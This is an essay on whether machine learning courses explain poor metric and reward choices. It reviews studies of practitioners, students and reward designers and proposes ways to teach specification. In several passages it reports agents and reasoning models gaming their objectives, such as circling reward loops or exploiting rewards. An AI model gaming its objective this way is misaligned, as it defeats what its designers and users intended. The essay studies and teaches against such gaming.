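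Hutchinson and colleagues distinguish between judging a learning algorithm and judging a model for a particular use. A researcher who claims that a new algorithm learns better than older ones needs to report the metric that earlier papers used, so that readers can compare the results. If a hospital wants to know what will happen to its patients, it needs a metric based on their care. A paper can report both metrics, and adding the second usually takes little extra work.

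Developers run into trouble when they use the first kind of metric for the second kind of problem. One of Guerdan's participants built software that marked school essays from 1 to 6, and initially chose the most prominent metric in the research literature, quadratic weighted kappa, which measures agreement with human markers and penalises each disagreement by the square of its size. Suppose a strong essay has a 40% chance of getting a 6 from human markers, a 40% chance of a 5 and a 20% chance of a 4. If the software gives it a 5, the average penalty is 0.6. If it gives a 6, the average penalty is 1.2, so a 5 is safer. The software almost never gave a 6, and some pupils submitted an essay dozens of times trying to get one. The developer eventually switched to a metric that balanced accuracy against giving pupils some chance of a perfect mark.

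Practitioners often discover problems by looking at how a model behaves, which published metrics don't reveal. For *Zeno*, Cabrera, Fu and colleagues (2023) interviewed 18 practitioners, from data scientists to heads of small companies. All 18 tried to improve summary metrics while developing a model, but they also checked it on real uses. Eleven made up their own inputs to look for failures. Ten built special test sets, such as sentences with common typing errors. The other eight did no systematic testing of this kind, though they all wanted to do more, and one said there was no easy way to set it up.

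Cabrera and colleagues interviewed a small sample, recruited partly through social media and personal contacts. They were also designing a tool for this kind of testing, so they had reason to look for unmet needs. Still, the interviews suggest that counts of metrics in papers underestimate how much practitioners check their models.

Those checks don't always influence the final decision. Fourteen of the 18 said they had difficulty explaining a model's performance to managers and others. One data scientist tested a text-analysis model separately for each client, because it had done worse on kinds of data it wasn't trained on, such as healthcare notes. The managers often based their decision on a high F1 score alone, although clients often needed different balances between false alarms and misses.

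## Whether courses explain these habits

Many courses give students an objective to optimise, and many practitioners later report a customary metric or predict whatever quantity they have on record. The courses may have created these habits, but practitioners might have developed them without any teaching, because they also have to cope with missing data, software defaults and reviewers who expect familiar numbers.

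Take a data scientist whose assignments always asked for the highest accuracy and who now reports accuracy at work. She may have learned this in class, but she may also have copied it from published papers. The teaching explanation would be more convincing if:

- people picked up the habit during a course and didn't have it before
- the habit was weaker in students who had practised choosing objectives than in similar students who hadn't
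- people who had never taken a course didn't have it.

None of the studies below directly tests the effect of a course on these habits. Comparing graduates of different courses wouldn't isolate that effect, because students choose their courses. Someone who signs up for an alignment elective may already worry about bad objectives.

### What students misunderstand about evaluation

Mike and Hazzan (2022), in *Base rate neglect in computer science education*, asked learners in introductory machine learning courses about a program that detects lions in photographs. The program never misses a lion, but it also reports a lion in 5% of photos without one. Only 1 photo in 1,000 contains a lion. The learners were asked how likely it is that a photo contains a lion when the program reports one.

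Out of 1,000 photos, the program will flag the one with the lion and about 50 others, so the answer is 1/51, or about 2%. Of the 98 learners who answered, 39% chose the correct answer from a list of options and 32% chose 95%. Those who chose 95% had apparently ignored how rare lions are, a mistake called base-rate neglect. Someone who makes this mistake when choosing a metric for a screening program could badly underestimate how many healthy people the program will alarm.

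But these learners hadn't yet had the lesson on measuring performance, so it can't have caused their mistake. The mistake is also common outside machine learning. Mike and Hazzan took their question from a 1978 study in which only 18% of doctors and medical students answered the medical version correctly.

The wording of the question may matter more. A further 153 learners answered both the lion question and a similar one about diseased tomato plants, which gave the error rate as 5 out of 100 healthy plants instead of 5%. Of these learners, 58% got the tomato question right and 50% the lion question. Among undergraduates, correct answers about lions rose from 20 of 51 in the earlier group to 42 of 68 in the later one. The researchers didn't assign learners to the groups at random, so the later group may have known more. High school computer science teachers did worst, with 5 of 26 correct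 in the earlier group and 9 of 34 in the later one. Teachers who make this mistake are unlikely to correct it in their pupils.

In *Machine Learning Students Overfit to Overfitting*, Valdenegro-Toro and Sabatelli (2022) come closer to blaming the teaching. They collected mistakes about overfitting from homework and exams in their own courses. The most common was to look only at the training loss, for example by assuming that a loss of zero proves a model has overfitted. Diagnosing overfitting also requires checking the loss on new data. A model with a loss of 0 in training and 0.01 on new examples may be excellent.

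The two lecturers think students struggle partly because teachers present overfitting as something a model either has or doesn't, when it is a matter of degree. Teaching could plausibly create this misconception, but the lecturers don't report how many students made each mistake, and they had no comparison class that was taught differently. They were still planning a controlled experiment.

One of their examples concerns the objective of k-means, an algorithm designed to sort data into k clusters with as little spread within each cluster as possible. The user has to choose k, and some students choose the highest value they can. With 100 data points and 100 clusters, every point has its own cluster and the spread is zero, which is the best possible score, but the clustering is useless. These students gamed the objective much as the brick-stacking agent did.

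### What student projects can reveal

*Identifying Common Errors in Open-Ended Machine Learning Projects* (2022) examined more than 2,500 blocks of code from 19 team projects by 63 students. Among the most common errors were using software libraries wrongly, tuning a model's settings badly and misusing the test data. These are mistakes in pursuing an objective rather than in choosing one, although open-ended projects might be expected to show how well students choose objectives.

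Zimmermann, Allin and Zhang (2023), in *Common Errors in Machine Learning Projects*, read 30 final reports from an undergraduate course to find out how students justified their decisions. They found some of the same errors and some new ones. For example, some students used word counts as inputs only with certain models, although other models can use them too. However, the assignment set the goal for everyone, which was to get the best accuracy on a hidden test set, so a study of such projects can't establish whether students know how to choose a goal.

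Zimmermann and colleagues add that some of these errors also appear in practitioners' work, and *Navigating Pitfalls* (2025) describes errors as common beyond formal education. This could mean that students take their mistakes with them to work, or equally that the tasks are hard for everyone.

*Beyond Models* (Mashmool, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) describes a compulsory master's course at the University of Bremen in which 26 students, in seven teams, designed and built a film recommendation system. In early assignments, they had to define goals for the users and the model, then work out the requirements, specifications and assumptions behind those goals. Some teams confused these concepts.

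The distinction is useful for choosing a target. Suppose a team wants to help people find films they enjoy, and decides to predict how many minutes of a film each person will watch. The team is assuming that people watch more of the films they enjoy. If it writes this assumption down, someone may think to check it against viewers who fall asleep while a film is playing.

The Bremen students needed machine learning experience to get onto the degree, and several said their earlier courses had concentrated on training models. This fits the idea that courses leave specification out. But the lecturers also found it hard to explain how detailed each kind of statement should be, and some students thought the assignments were vague. Only 14 students answered the questionnaire, with no comparison group, so it is unclear whether the confusion came from earlier courses, this course or the difficulty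 of the task.

### How people without training give rewards

Designers can also write rewards that an agent collects without doing the task. Some of the best evidence against blaming courses for this comes from people who had probably never taken one. For *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (2015), Ho, Littman and colleagues recruited 39 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small online jobs for pay. The participants had to train cartoon dogs to walk along a path to a house and stay out of a garden. After each step, they could give the dog anything from a mild shock to a few treats.

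The researchers wanted to know what people thought a reward was for. Someone who says "good dog" may only mean that the dog's last step was correct, and expect the dog to understand that, whereas a reward function gives an agent something to collect.

Suppose a trainer gives a dog a reward of 0.5 for each step that ends on the path and −0.5 for each step that ends in the garden. The dog can walk three steps along the path, cut back through the garden in two, and take one more step onto the path to return to where it started. It earns 4 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 1 on every lap. A patient dog that cared only about reward would keep circling and never go into the house, because going inside ends the rewards.

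Of the 39 participants, 36 gave responses that would let a dog gain net reward from this loop, and only one gave responses suited to a reward-maximising dog. Seventeen mostly rewarded correct steps and punished incorrect ones. Another 17 tended to reward any step on the path, even one away from the house, so a dog could gain net reward by pacing back and forth. The participants hadn't assumed that dogs ignore the future, since 92% said a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four rounds of praise to getting nothing.

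In a second experiment, 37 people trained a single dog over eight simulated days. They gave smaller rewards as the dog improved, but on the last day 24 of them still let it gain a net reward by repeating the loop. The title of the team's later article states its conclusion: *People teach with rewards and punishments as communication, not reinforcements*.

Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, showed how this habit affects an agent that does maximise reward. Their Mechanical Turk participants pressed one key for reward and another for punishment while a simulated robot looked for water in a small maze. The robot learned to predict its trainer's responses and used the predictions as its reward function. In 35 of 42 cases, that reward function contained a loop with a positive total reward. Half of the trainers who punished more than they rewarded still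 created such a loop.

The damage this did depended on the discount factor γ. At γ = 0, the robot could follow its trainer's feedback one step at a time. At γ = 0.99, a loop that gives a reward of 0.5 per step is worth about 0.5/(1 − 0.99) = 50, which may be more than the robot can get by going to the water. Robots with γ = 0 reached the water in all five attempts significantly more often than those with γ = 0.9 or γ = 1.

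Some trainers seem to have adapted. When γ was 0.99 or 1, most gave more punishment than reward, and one trainer in the γ = 0.9 group reported that only the punishment key worked. So people may be able to correct the habit once they see its effects, which is a reason to have students run the rewards they write.

A course can't have created a habit that people already had, though it may have failed to correct it. Trained people have the habit too. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues asked practitioners to write reward functions for a simulated agent. The practitioners often judged how good each step was in isolation, and 53% of their reward functions were invalid, meaning that the best policy under the reward was not the best by the true measure of the task. The dog trainers' rate was higher, at 36 of 39, but this isn't evidence that training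 helps, because the dog trainers responded to a dog as it moved, while the practitioners wrote a function in advance.

Experts, including the teams behind the glider and the Dota program, also depart from Sutton and Barto's advice to reward only the end result. If reading a textbook were enough to form a habit, we might expect fewer rewards for intermediate steps. But their textbook also adds an exploration bonus in a maze example, and students may remember the examples better than the advice.

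### Other possible causes

Several features of practitioners' work could produce the same habits. The table gives a test for each explanation.

| Possible cause | Habit it could explain | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers and benchmarks require familiar metrics | Reporting accuracy or F1 | Ask the same researchers to choose a metric for a hospital's private use |
| Software defaults | Keeping a threshold of 0.5 | Give some users a version that makes them enter a threshold |
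| Missing data | Predicting a poor proxy | Give the team the records it lacks |
| Rewards too rare to learn from | Adding bonuses for intermediate steps | Use a task that an agent can learn quickly without bonuses |
| Teaching | Failing to check an objective against its purpose | Assign people at random to different lessons |

Missing data is the best-supported explanation for poor targets. CarCorp's data scientists wanted to predict dealers' decisions but lacked data on them. A better course would not have supplied that data, though it might have helped them decide whether a credit score above 500 was a good enough substitute.

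The need to publish may well explain how researchers choose metrics, because readers have to be able to compare new results with older ones. But it can't explain why the managers relied on a high F1 score, since they weren't trying to publish anything.

There is less evidence on defaults, and it doesn't include a count of how many developers keep scikit-learn's threshold of 0.5. Even if most do, their reasons may differ. Some may not know that the right threshold depends on how serious each kind of error is, and a lesson would help them. Others may know this but have nobody who can tell them how serious the errors are.

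When rewards are rare, learning is slow, so designers add bonuses, as the glider's designers did. But they don't have to choose an unsafe bonus when a potential-based one is available. A designer who has never come across that formula may add a simple reward for progress, which the agent can collect repeatedly by moving in a loop. A gap in teaching therefore makes a bad bonus more likely once slow learning has created the need for one.

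Teaching therefore seems a weak explanation for poor targets and customary metrics, which practitioners often choose for other reasons. It more plausibly explains mistakes that a designer could catch with a short calculation, such as a reward that an agent can collect by walking in circles.

### An experiment on reward design

Researchers could test this last possibility by recruiting people who have finished an introductory reinforcement-learning course and randomly assigning them to one of two short modules. One module would teach specification by having participants add up the reward for several complete runs, look for loops that keep adding reward, and compare the best policy with the stated purpose. The other would cover a different topic, such as how to make an algorithm learn faster, and would take just as long, so that extra study time could not explain any difference between the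 groups.

Two weeks later, all participants would write a reward function for the same new task. It might involve a robot that delivers parcels in a building and can take either a short route across a wet floor or a longer dry one. The instructions would describe the purpose in words, including how many minutes of delay are as bad as one fall. The researchers would record each draft and ask participants to explain their decisions aloud, which would show whether they checked the total reward or only judged individual steps.

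The building should be small enough for a computer to find the best policy under each submitted reward. The researchers could then score that policy by a measure they had written down beforehand. If another policy scored higher, the reward would be invalid. Nobody would have to judge the rewards by eye or know which module a participant had taken.

A task with such a precise purpose tests only part of specification, because participants don't have to decide what the robot should achieve. A second task could leave the purpose vague and ask participants to defend their choice in writing. Independent graders would mark the defences without knowing each writer's group.

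If fewer people in the specification group wrote invalid rewards, the experiment would show that teaching can reduce the mistake, but not that ordinary courses had caused it. To measure the effect of an ordinary course, a university with more applicants than places could admit students by lottery and later give the delivery task to both those admitted and those turned away. The untaught group would then be just as interested in the subject.

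The experiment needs enough people to distinguish a real improvement from luck. Suppose 53% of the comparison group write an invalid reward, as in the study by Booth and colleagues, and the module lowers this to 30%. With equal groups, the number needed in each is

n = [1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ = 0.53, p₂ = 0.30 and p is their average, 0.415. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false positive to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real (80% power). Filling in the numbers gives

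n = [1.96 × 0.697 + 0.84 × 0.678]² / 0.23² = 3.74 / 0.0529 ≈ 71

so the experiment needs about 71 people per group, or 142 altogether. A more cautious version of the formula, which corrects for the fact that people come in whole numbers, gives about 80 per group.

Detecting a smaller benefit from the module, such as a drop in the rate from 53% to 40%, would take about 230 people per group. Assigning whole classes instead of individuals also raises the number, because classmates share a teacher and talk to each other. With classes of 20, and 5% of the variation in results lying between classes, the original 71 people per group would become about 139, or seven classes.

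Education researchers are already planning experiments of roughly this kind. In *Teaching Machine Learning Through Cricket*, Ameen, Islam and colleagues (2025) propose randomly assigning 60 to 80 students to a course with cricket examples or one with the usual abstract examples. In the cricket course, students write a reward for a batting team and see how the team's strategy changes when they reward it for keeping players in as well as for winning. The planned tests measure whether students understand the concepts and can apply them to new problems, but not whether their rewards are valid. An experiment on reward design with 35 people in each group would have only about a 50% chance of detecting a fall from 53% to 30%.

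## Specification skills that courses leave out, and ways to teach them

A module on specification, such as the one in the proposed experiment, needs something to teach. Six skills would prevent or expose most of the mistakes described so far:

- eliciting costs from the people affected
- testing a proxy against the thing it stands for
- predicting the best policy under a reward before training
- keeping the training reward apart from the measure of success
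- searching for cases where the objective misleads
- recording the choice and the reasons for it.

Some teaching material already covers some of these skills. Students who do the micromort exercise elicit a cost, and those who follow Knox's lecture predict what behavior a reward will encourage. But none of the courses described earlier clearly requires students to use all six skills on one problem.

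These skills may matter more as models improve. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) compared four pairs of open-source models and found that using reinforcement learning to train models to reason raised their rate of specification gaming by 32% to 170%.

### Asking people what a crash is worth

Suppose a town wants a self-driving shuttle to take passengers 10 km to a hospital. The designer writes a reward of +1 for a completed trip, −10 for a crash and 0 for staying in the depot. This puts the three outcomes in the right order, but it also implies how much risk the shuttle should take. If the chance of a crash is q, a trip is worth

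(1 − q) × 1 + q × (−10) = 1 − 11q

on average. Staying in the depot is worth 0, so the agent prefers to drive unless q exceeds 1/11, or about 9%. At that rate the shuttle completes ten trips for every crash. If crashes happen halfway, that is one every 105 km.

This calculation comes from Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023), in *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*. It uses the continuity condition described earlier.

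A designer can also run the calculation backwards. He or she asks people how high the risk of a crash would have to be before they would rather the shuttle didn't run. If they answer one trip in 100,000, the penalty has to be

(1 − q) / q = 0.99999 / 0.00001 = 99,999

which is about ten thousand times the original penalty.

Different people will give different answers. A patient who can't drive may accept more risk than a cyclist who shares the road with the shuttle but never rides in it. If the cyclist's limit is one crash in ten million trips, the penalty rises to about 10 million. Knox and colleagues list many others with an interest in how a car drives, including manufacturers, regulators and nearby residents, and note that the right weights may vary by region. A lecturer could have students interview three people with different interests, convert each answer into a penalty, and defend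 the one they would use.

People find tiny probabilities hard to judge, so it helps to give them a familiar comparison, such as the accident rate of human drivers. The designer can also express fuel, repairs and delays in dollars so that they are easy to add up, although someone still has to put a price on an injury.

### Testing a proxy

The town also wants passengers to be comfortable. The shuttle can't measure comfort, so the designer penalises strong acceleration and braking. But this proxy misses some causes of discomfort, such as the alarm passengers feel when the shuttle brakes safely but later than a human driver would.

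One way to test the proxy is to ask passengers to rank several rides, then compare their ranking with the proxy's. The rides must include some on which the rankings might differ, such as one with late but gentle braking, because a bad proxy may pass if every ride is slow and uneventful.

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turn this kind of comparison into a score for a whole reward function. They take pairs of outcomes and count how often the reward and a person agree on which is better. If there are no ties, the score is

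(pairs that agree − pairs that disagree) / all pairs

so it runs from −1 to 1. In their example, arriving safely earns 10, staying parked earns 0 and crashing earns −50. A fourth option has a 90% chance of arriving and a 10% chance of crashing, so it is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. The reward therefore ranks this gamble above staying parked, whereas a sensible person would rather stay parked. The other five pairs agree, and the score is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

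The score weights every pair equally, so a student should also look at the disagreements. The only disagreement here is over whether to accept a 10% chance of a crash, which is more serious than a disagreement over two slightly different routes.

### Predicting the best policy before training

Students can practise prediction on a grid small enough to work out by hand. *Q-Learning Lab* (Jueng, 2026) describes a browser tool for undergraduates in which an agent crosses a grid of 25 squares. Reaching the goal takes eight steps and gives a reward of 10, each earlier step gives −0.1, and the discount factor γ is 0.95. A pit four steps away ends the run and normally gives −10, but students can change its reward.

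Suppose a student sets the pit's reward to +5. From the start, the two destinations are worth

goal: 0.95⁷ × 10 − 0.1 × (1 + 0.95 + … + 0.95⁶) ≈ 6.98 − 0.60 = 6.38

pit: 0.95³ × 5 − 0.1 × (1 + 0.95 + 0.95²) ≈ 4.29 − 0.29 = 4.00

so the best policy still goes to the goal. The pit becomes the better choice only if its reward is above about 7.77. At +20 it is worth 16.86.

Jueng trained ten agents with a pit reward of +5 and ten with +20, and all twenty learned to go to the pit. The +20 agents were following the reward correctly, so the designer would have to change the reward. The +5 agents had failed to find the best policy, because the nearby pit kept ending their runs before they could discover the goal. The remedy for them is to make the agent explore more.

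Anyone who only watched the agents would probably blame the reward in both cases. Jueng admits to initially mistaking the +5 case for reward hacking, and the learner whose language model produced random numbers made a similar mistake. A student who has worked out the best policy beforehand can tell the two problems apart.

### Keeping the training reward apart from the measure of success

A penalty of 99,999 may reflect what the town wants but work poorly in training. An untrained shuttle crashes so often that it may learn never to leave the depot. The designer might then cut the penalty to 10 to get the shuttle moving, and forget that the lower figure was meant only for training.

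Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its full value as the agent improves. The full penalty remains the measure of success throughout. Suppose the shuttle has trained with a penalty of 10 and now crashes on 1% of trips. Its average training reward is 0.99 − 0.10 = 0.89, close to the maximum of 1, so a designer who tracks only the training reward would think the shuttle was nearly ready. With the full penalty, it averages 0.99 − 999.99 = −999, far worse than staying in the depot.

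### Eight checks for a reward function

Knox and colleagues offer eight "sanity checks" for rewards that draw on several of these skills. Failing any of the first five means the reward has a fault, and failing any of the last three is a warning.

| Check | Sign of trouble | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe shaping | The reward encourages a way of behaving, such as keeping to the middle of the lane, instead of measuring outcomes | Define the true reward separately, and use a safe form of shaping or none |
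| 2. Order of preference | People agree that one run is better, but the reward prefers the other | Change the reward to match |
| 3. Risk tolerance | The reward favours gambles that people would refuse | Adjust it to the risk they accept |
| 4. Loopholes | Trained agents repeatedly do something undesirable that earns reward | Stop rewarding it |
| 5. Missing attributes | An outcome that people care about doesn't affect the reward | Add it |
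| 6. Redundant attributes | Two terms count the same outcome, such as a crash penalty and a repair bill | Count it once |
| 7. Trial and error | The designer keeps adjusting the reward until the agent does well | Change the true reward only to measure outcomes better, and tune any shaping separately |
| 8. Incomplete description | The write-up omits the reward, the discount factor, the length of a step or what ends a run | Write out the whole problem, with reasons |

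The shuttle's original reward passes the second check but fails the third and fifth, because it permits far too much risk and leaves out comfort. A reward of 1 for each kilometre and −3 for a crash would fail the second, because crashing halfway, after 5 km, would score 5 − 3 = 2, which is better than staying in the depot. Researchers need these checks too, since most of the published driving rewards that Knox and colleagues could test failed the first three.

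The fourth check usually needs a trained agent. After seeing the agent do something undesirable, the student calculates the return for that run and for a version of it changed just enough to remove the bad behaviour. If the bad run has the higher return, the reward probably has a loophole.

The seventh check is meant to catch rewards designed by trial and error, which Sutton and Barto describe as normal practice. Trial and error can leave the designer with a reward that works only for one learning algorithm or one length of training. Adjusting the reward is reasonable, however, if the designer has learned something about the goal from watching the agent, such as that passengers mind late braking.

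The checks are much better at finding faults than at showing what to write instead, and some depend on judgement. Knox and colleagues call their own search for missing attributes highly subjective.

### Treating a written reward as evidence

A reward can pass all eight checks and still fail in a situation nobody thought of. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) therefore proposes that a robot treat its written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted, rather than as the definition of it.

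"Inverse Reward Design" gives the example of an engineer, Alice, who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She writes a reward that works well on maps of dirt and grass. The robot later meets lava, which her reward doesn't penalise, so a robot that follows the reward literally may drive into it.

Inverse reward design assumes that Alice probably chose a reward that produces good behaviour on the maps she had in mind:

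P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true value of the resulting behaviour on those maps)

where "∝" means "is proportional to" and a larger β means a more skilful designer. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible true reward:

P(true reward | written reward) ∝ P(written reward | true reward) × P(true reward)

where the last term is what the robot believed beforehand.

Suppose the robot considers two possibilities, that lava is harmless and that each square of it reduces the reward by 10. Alice's maps contained no lava, so her reward would have worked equally well in both cases. It provides no evidence about lava, so the robot should remain as unsure as before. The maps did contain grass, so her reward is good evidence that she wanted the robot to avoid grass.

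Suppose crossing two squares of lava would save three steps, each worth 1. The robot gains 3 if lava is harmless and loses 17 if it isn't. If the robot assigns a 10% probability to lava being harmful, the average gain is 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 17 = 1, so a robot that maximises the average would cross. In the experiments, the robot instead plans for the worst of the plausible rewards, so here it would go round.

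In simulations, this robot entered lava less often than one that took the reward literally, even when it had no category for lava. Both robots did worse when software first labelled each square as a familiar type of terrain. The literal robot was then fairly likely to meet lava labelled as the target, and the labels made it harder for the other robot to infer which rewards were plausible. Because it prepares for the worst, the robot would also avoid unfamiliar things that are good, such as a pot of gold. The method requires the robot to consider at least one reward close to the true one, and it assumes that human errors follow a simple pattern. The researchers didn't test it with human designers.

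Students can use the same reasoning without any software. For each number in a reward, they can ask whether changing it would have changed the result of any of their tests. If not, the tests provide no support for that number. A designer who has tested a shuttle only on dry roads has no evidence that its reward balances speed and safety correctly on ice. A lecturer could also have students exchange rewards and lists of test cases, then find two different purposes that fit both the reward and the tests. The original designer would have to explain which purpose they intended and add a test that distinguishes the two.

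### Trials of aids for designers

Researchers have built tools to help with some of these skills and tested them on people. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) uses inverse reward design to search for driving situations where a reward leads to unwanted behavior, choosing those that would reveal the most about what the designer wants. The designer sees how the car behaves in them and then revises the reward. These situations don't always look difficult. In one, the car crashed on a fairly empty road with only two other vehicles.

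*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) describes a method in which people write a separate reward for each environment and software combines them. This avoids the common problem of fixing the behaviour in one environment and breaking it in another.

Two trials have tested the alignment score described earlier. In the 2025 trial, participants chose between pairs of finished reward functions for an agent that had to find food and water. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) gave participants the harder task of adjusting eight weights in a reward function for landing a simulated spacecraft.

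| Aid | Participants | Design | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment score for choosing a reward (Muslimani and colleagues, 2025) | 11 practitioners | Each worked with and without the score | Chose the better reward 65% of the time without it, 93% with it, and 95% with a chart as well |
| Alignment score for setting weights (Muslimani and colleagues, 2026) | 11 practitioners | Random assignment, 6 with the score and 5 without | Landed on the pad in 63% of attempts with it and 20% without |
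| Suggested test cases (He and Dragan) | 14 robotics experts | Compared with random cases and with ones that looked hard | Fewest driving violations with the suggested cases |
| One environment at a time (Ratner and colleagues) | 30 online workers for a grid and 60 for a robot arm | Each designed rewards both separately and for all environments at once | Separate design took 51.4% less time and led to 69.8% less regret |

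Regret is the amount by which the robot's behaviour falls short of the best possible under the true reward.

All four trials show that an aid can help people while they are using it, but none shows that they learned anything, because the researchers didn't take the aid away and give participants a new task. The closest thing to evidence of learning is in Ratner and colleagues' pilot study of the robot arm, where they report strong learning effects. People apparently improved with practice, but the researchers varied the order of the two methods to cancel this effect and didn't test whether it carried over to other tasks.

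The size of the benefit is also uncertain. In the 2025 trial, the "expert" preferences behind the score came from the same measure that the researchers used to decide which reward was better, so showing participants the score came close to giving them the answer. More worryingly, more than half performed no better than chance without the score, although three made no mistakes.

The 2026 trial was a fairer test, because a person ranked the landings and both groups could see the return their reward gave each landing. The difference was statistically significant on a one-sided test (p = 0.042). But the group without the score averaged 20%, with a standard error of 20 percentage points. With five people, that is possible only if one person's reward worked nearly every time and the other four people's rewards almost never worked. If one more person in that group had succeeded, the gap would have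 been much smaller. The score didn't save much work either. People who had it changed their weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 for the others.

Ratner and colleagues showed participants the path the robot should take, so the participants practised turning a given goal into numbers but didn't have to choose the goal. The experts in He and Dragan's study came from the researchers' own institution and may not be typical of designers elsewhere.

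These trials also took place outside courses, so they can't show whether an aid would work in a class. Jueng has checked that the grid tool's calculations are correct but hasn't yet tested it on students, and plans a classroom study. The master's course in Bremen did have students write down goals and assumptions, but its small survey can't show how much they learned from this.

### Reward Reports as a documentation exercise

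The remaining skill is recording the choice of objective and the reasons for it. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposes a template with six sections. The right-hand column below shows what a student might write for the shuttle.

| Section | What it records | Possible entry |
|---|---|---|
| System details | Who runs the system, and when the reward is in use | The town's transport office, from March |
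| Optimisation intent | The goal, the quantities in the reward, others to monitor, and known failures | Safe and prompt trips. Monitor waiting times in each district |
| Institutional interface | Whom the system affects and how they can object | Passengers, cyclists and residents can appeal to the council |
| Implementation | How the designers built the reward and measure its parts | The crash penalty comes from interviews with 40 residents |
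| Evaluation | The tests and their limits | Simulated trips, none on icy roads |
| System maintenance | When to review the report, and a log of changes | Every three months, and after any crash |

The section on intent separates the quantities in the reward from "oversight metrics", which people monitor but don't train the system on. Designers must explain why they left each oversight metric out of the reward. For waiting times, a student might answer that a shuttle rewarded for reducing them could leave before slower passengers had boarded.

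Gilbert and colleagues expect designers to update the report after release, and consider its change log the main difference from other kinds of documentation. The report would also be useful in class, where students could write the sections on intent and affected people before training, then add an entry with a reason whenever they changed the reward. The reasons would help separate changes that reflect a better understanding of the goal, such as "Added a penalty for late braking because passengers disliked it", from training aids, such as "Doubled the progress bonus because the agent was slow". Training aids should be left out of the measure of success.

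Using the Reward Reports template in courses would give it a new purpose. Gilbert, Dean and colleagues intended it for regulators, standards bodies and civil society groups in their 2022 policy paper, *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports*. The template's creators have also completed reports for several real systems, including one for Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3 that includes questions such as which outputs would make the designers take the chatbot offline and who can veto its public use. Students could begin by looking for gaps in one of these reports.

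But documentation can become a formality. Mehta, Rogers and Gilbert (2023), in *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems*, describe how environmental impact statements in the United States came to justify projects instead of holding their planners to account. They also find that Reward Reports fall short of tracking a system's performance on key measures over time. A student could likewise pick a reward and invent the reasons afterwards. Collecting the first draft before training starts would make this harder.

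### Objections from the classroom

Some of these skills fit inside existing exercises, which matters because the curriculum guidelines leave little time for AI and anything new would displace something else. A lecturer who sets a problem with a finished loss matrix can leave the matrix blank, and the shuttle calculation takes a few minutes. Jueng's 50-minute lesson plan sets aside ten minutes for reward design. Interviewing people and keeping a Reward Report would take weeks, so they suit a project better than an introductory course. Lecturers with full syllabuses therefore have good reason not to teach all six skills in such a course, but they can still make time to teach students to predict what a reward will encourage.

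Grading is a harder problem. If 300 students each submit a report that takes ten minutes to read, one marker needs 50 hours. On a small grid, a script can do part of the work by finding the best policy under each student's reward and comparing it with the policy the student predicted. This check works for any reward, so students can choose freely and still get a reliable mark, though a person would still have to grade their reasons.

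A marking scheme for those reasons is itself a proxy, and students may game it. If it gives a point for every affected group they name, they will name many groups and may not talk to any of them. The lecturer could test this proxy the way students test theirs, by asking experienced designers to rank ten reports and comparing that ranking with the marks.

Students can learn part of specification before they have worked in a field. Designers often work for experts in other fields and have to ask them what matters, and students can practise asking. Deciding what matters without an expert's help does seem to require experience in the field. A student who has never worked in a hospital may not know that a delivery robot mustn't block a corridor during an emergency, and the check for missing attributes won't help someone who can't think of any.

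Turning a known goal into a reward seems to require less experience. The online workers in the study by Ratner and colleagues weren't practitioners, yet they could set the weights for a robot arm once they had seen the path it should take. To teach students to notice what a reward leaves out, lecturers can choose a setting students already know, such as a campus shuttle or a canteen queue, where they are among the people affected. Omissions would be easier to notice there, though this might not prepare students to find them in a reward for a hospital.
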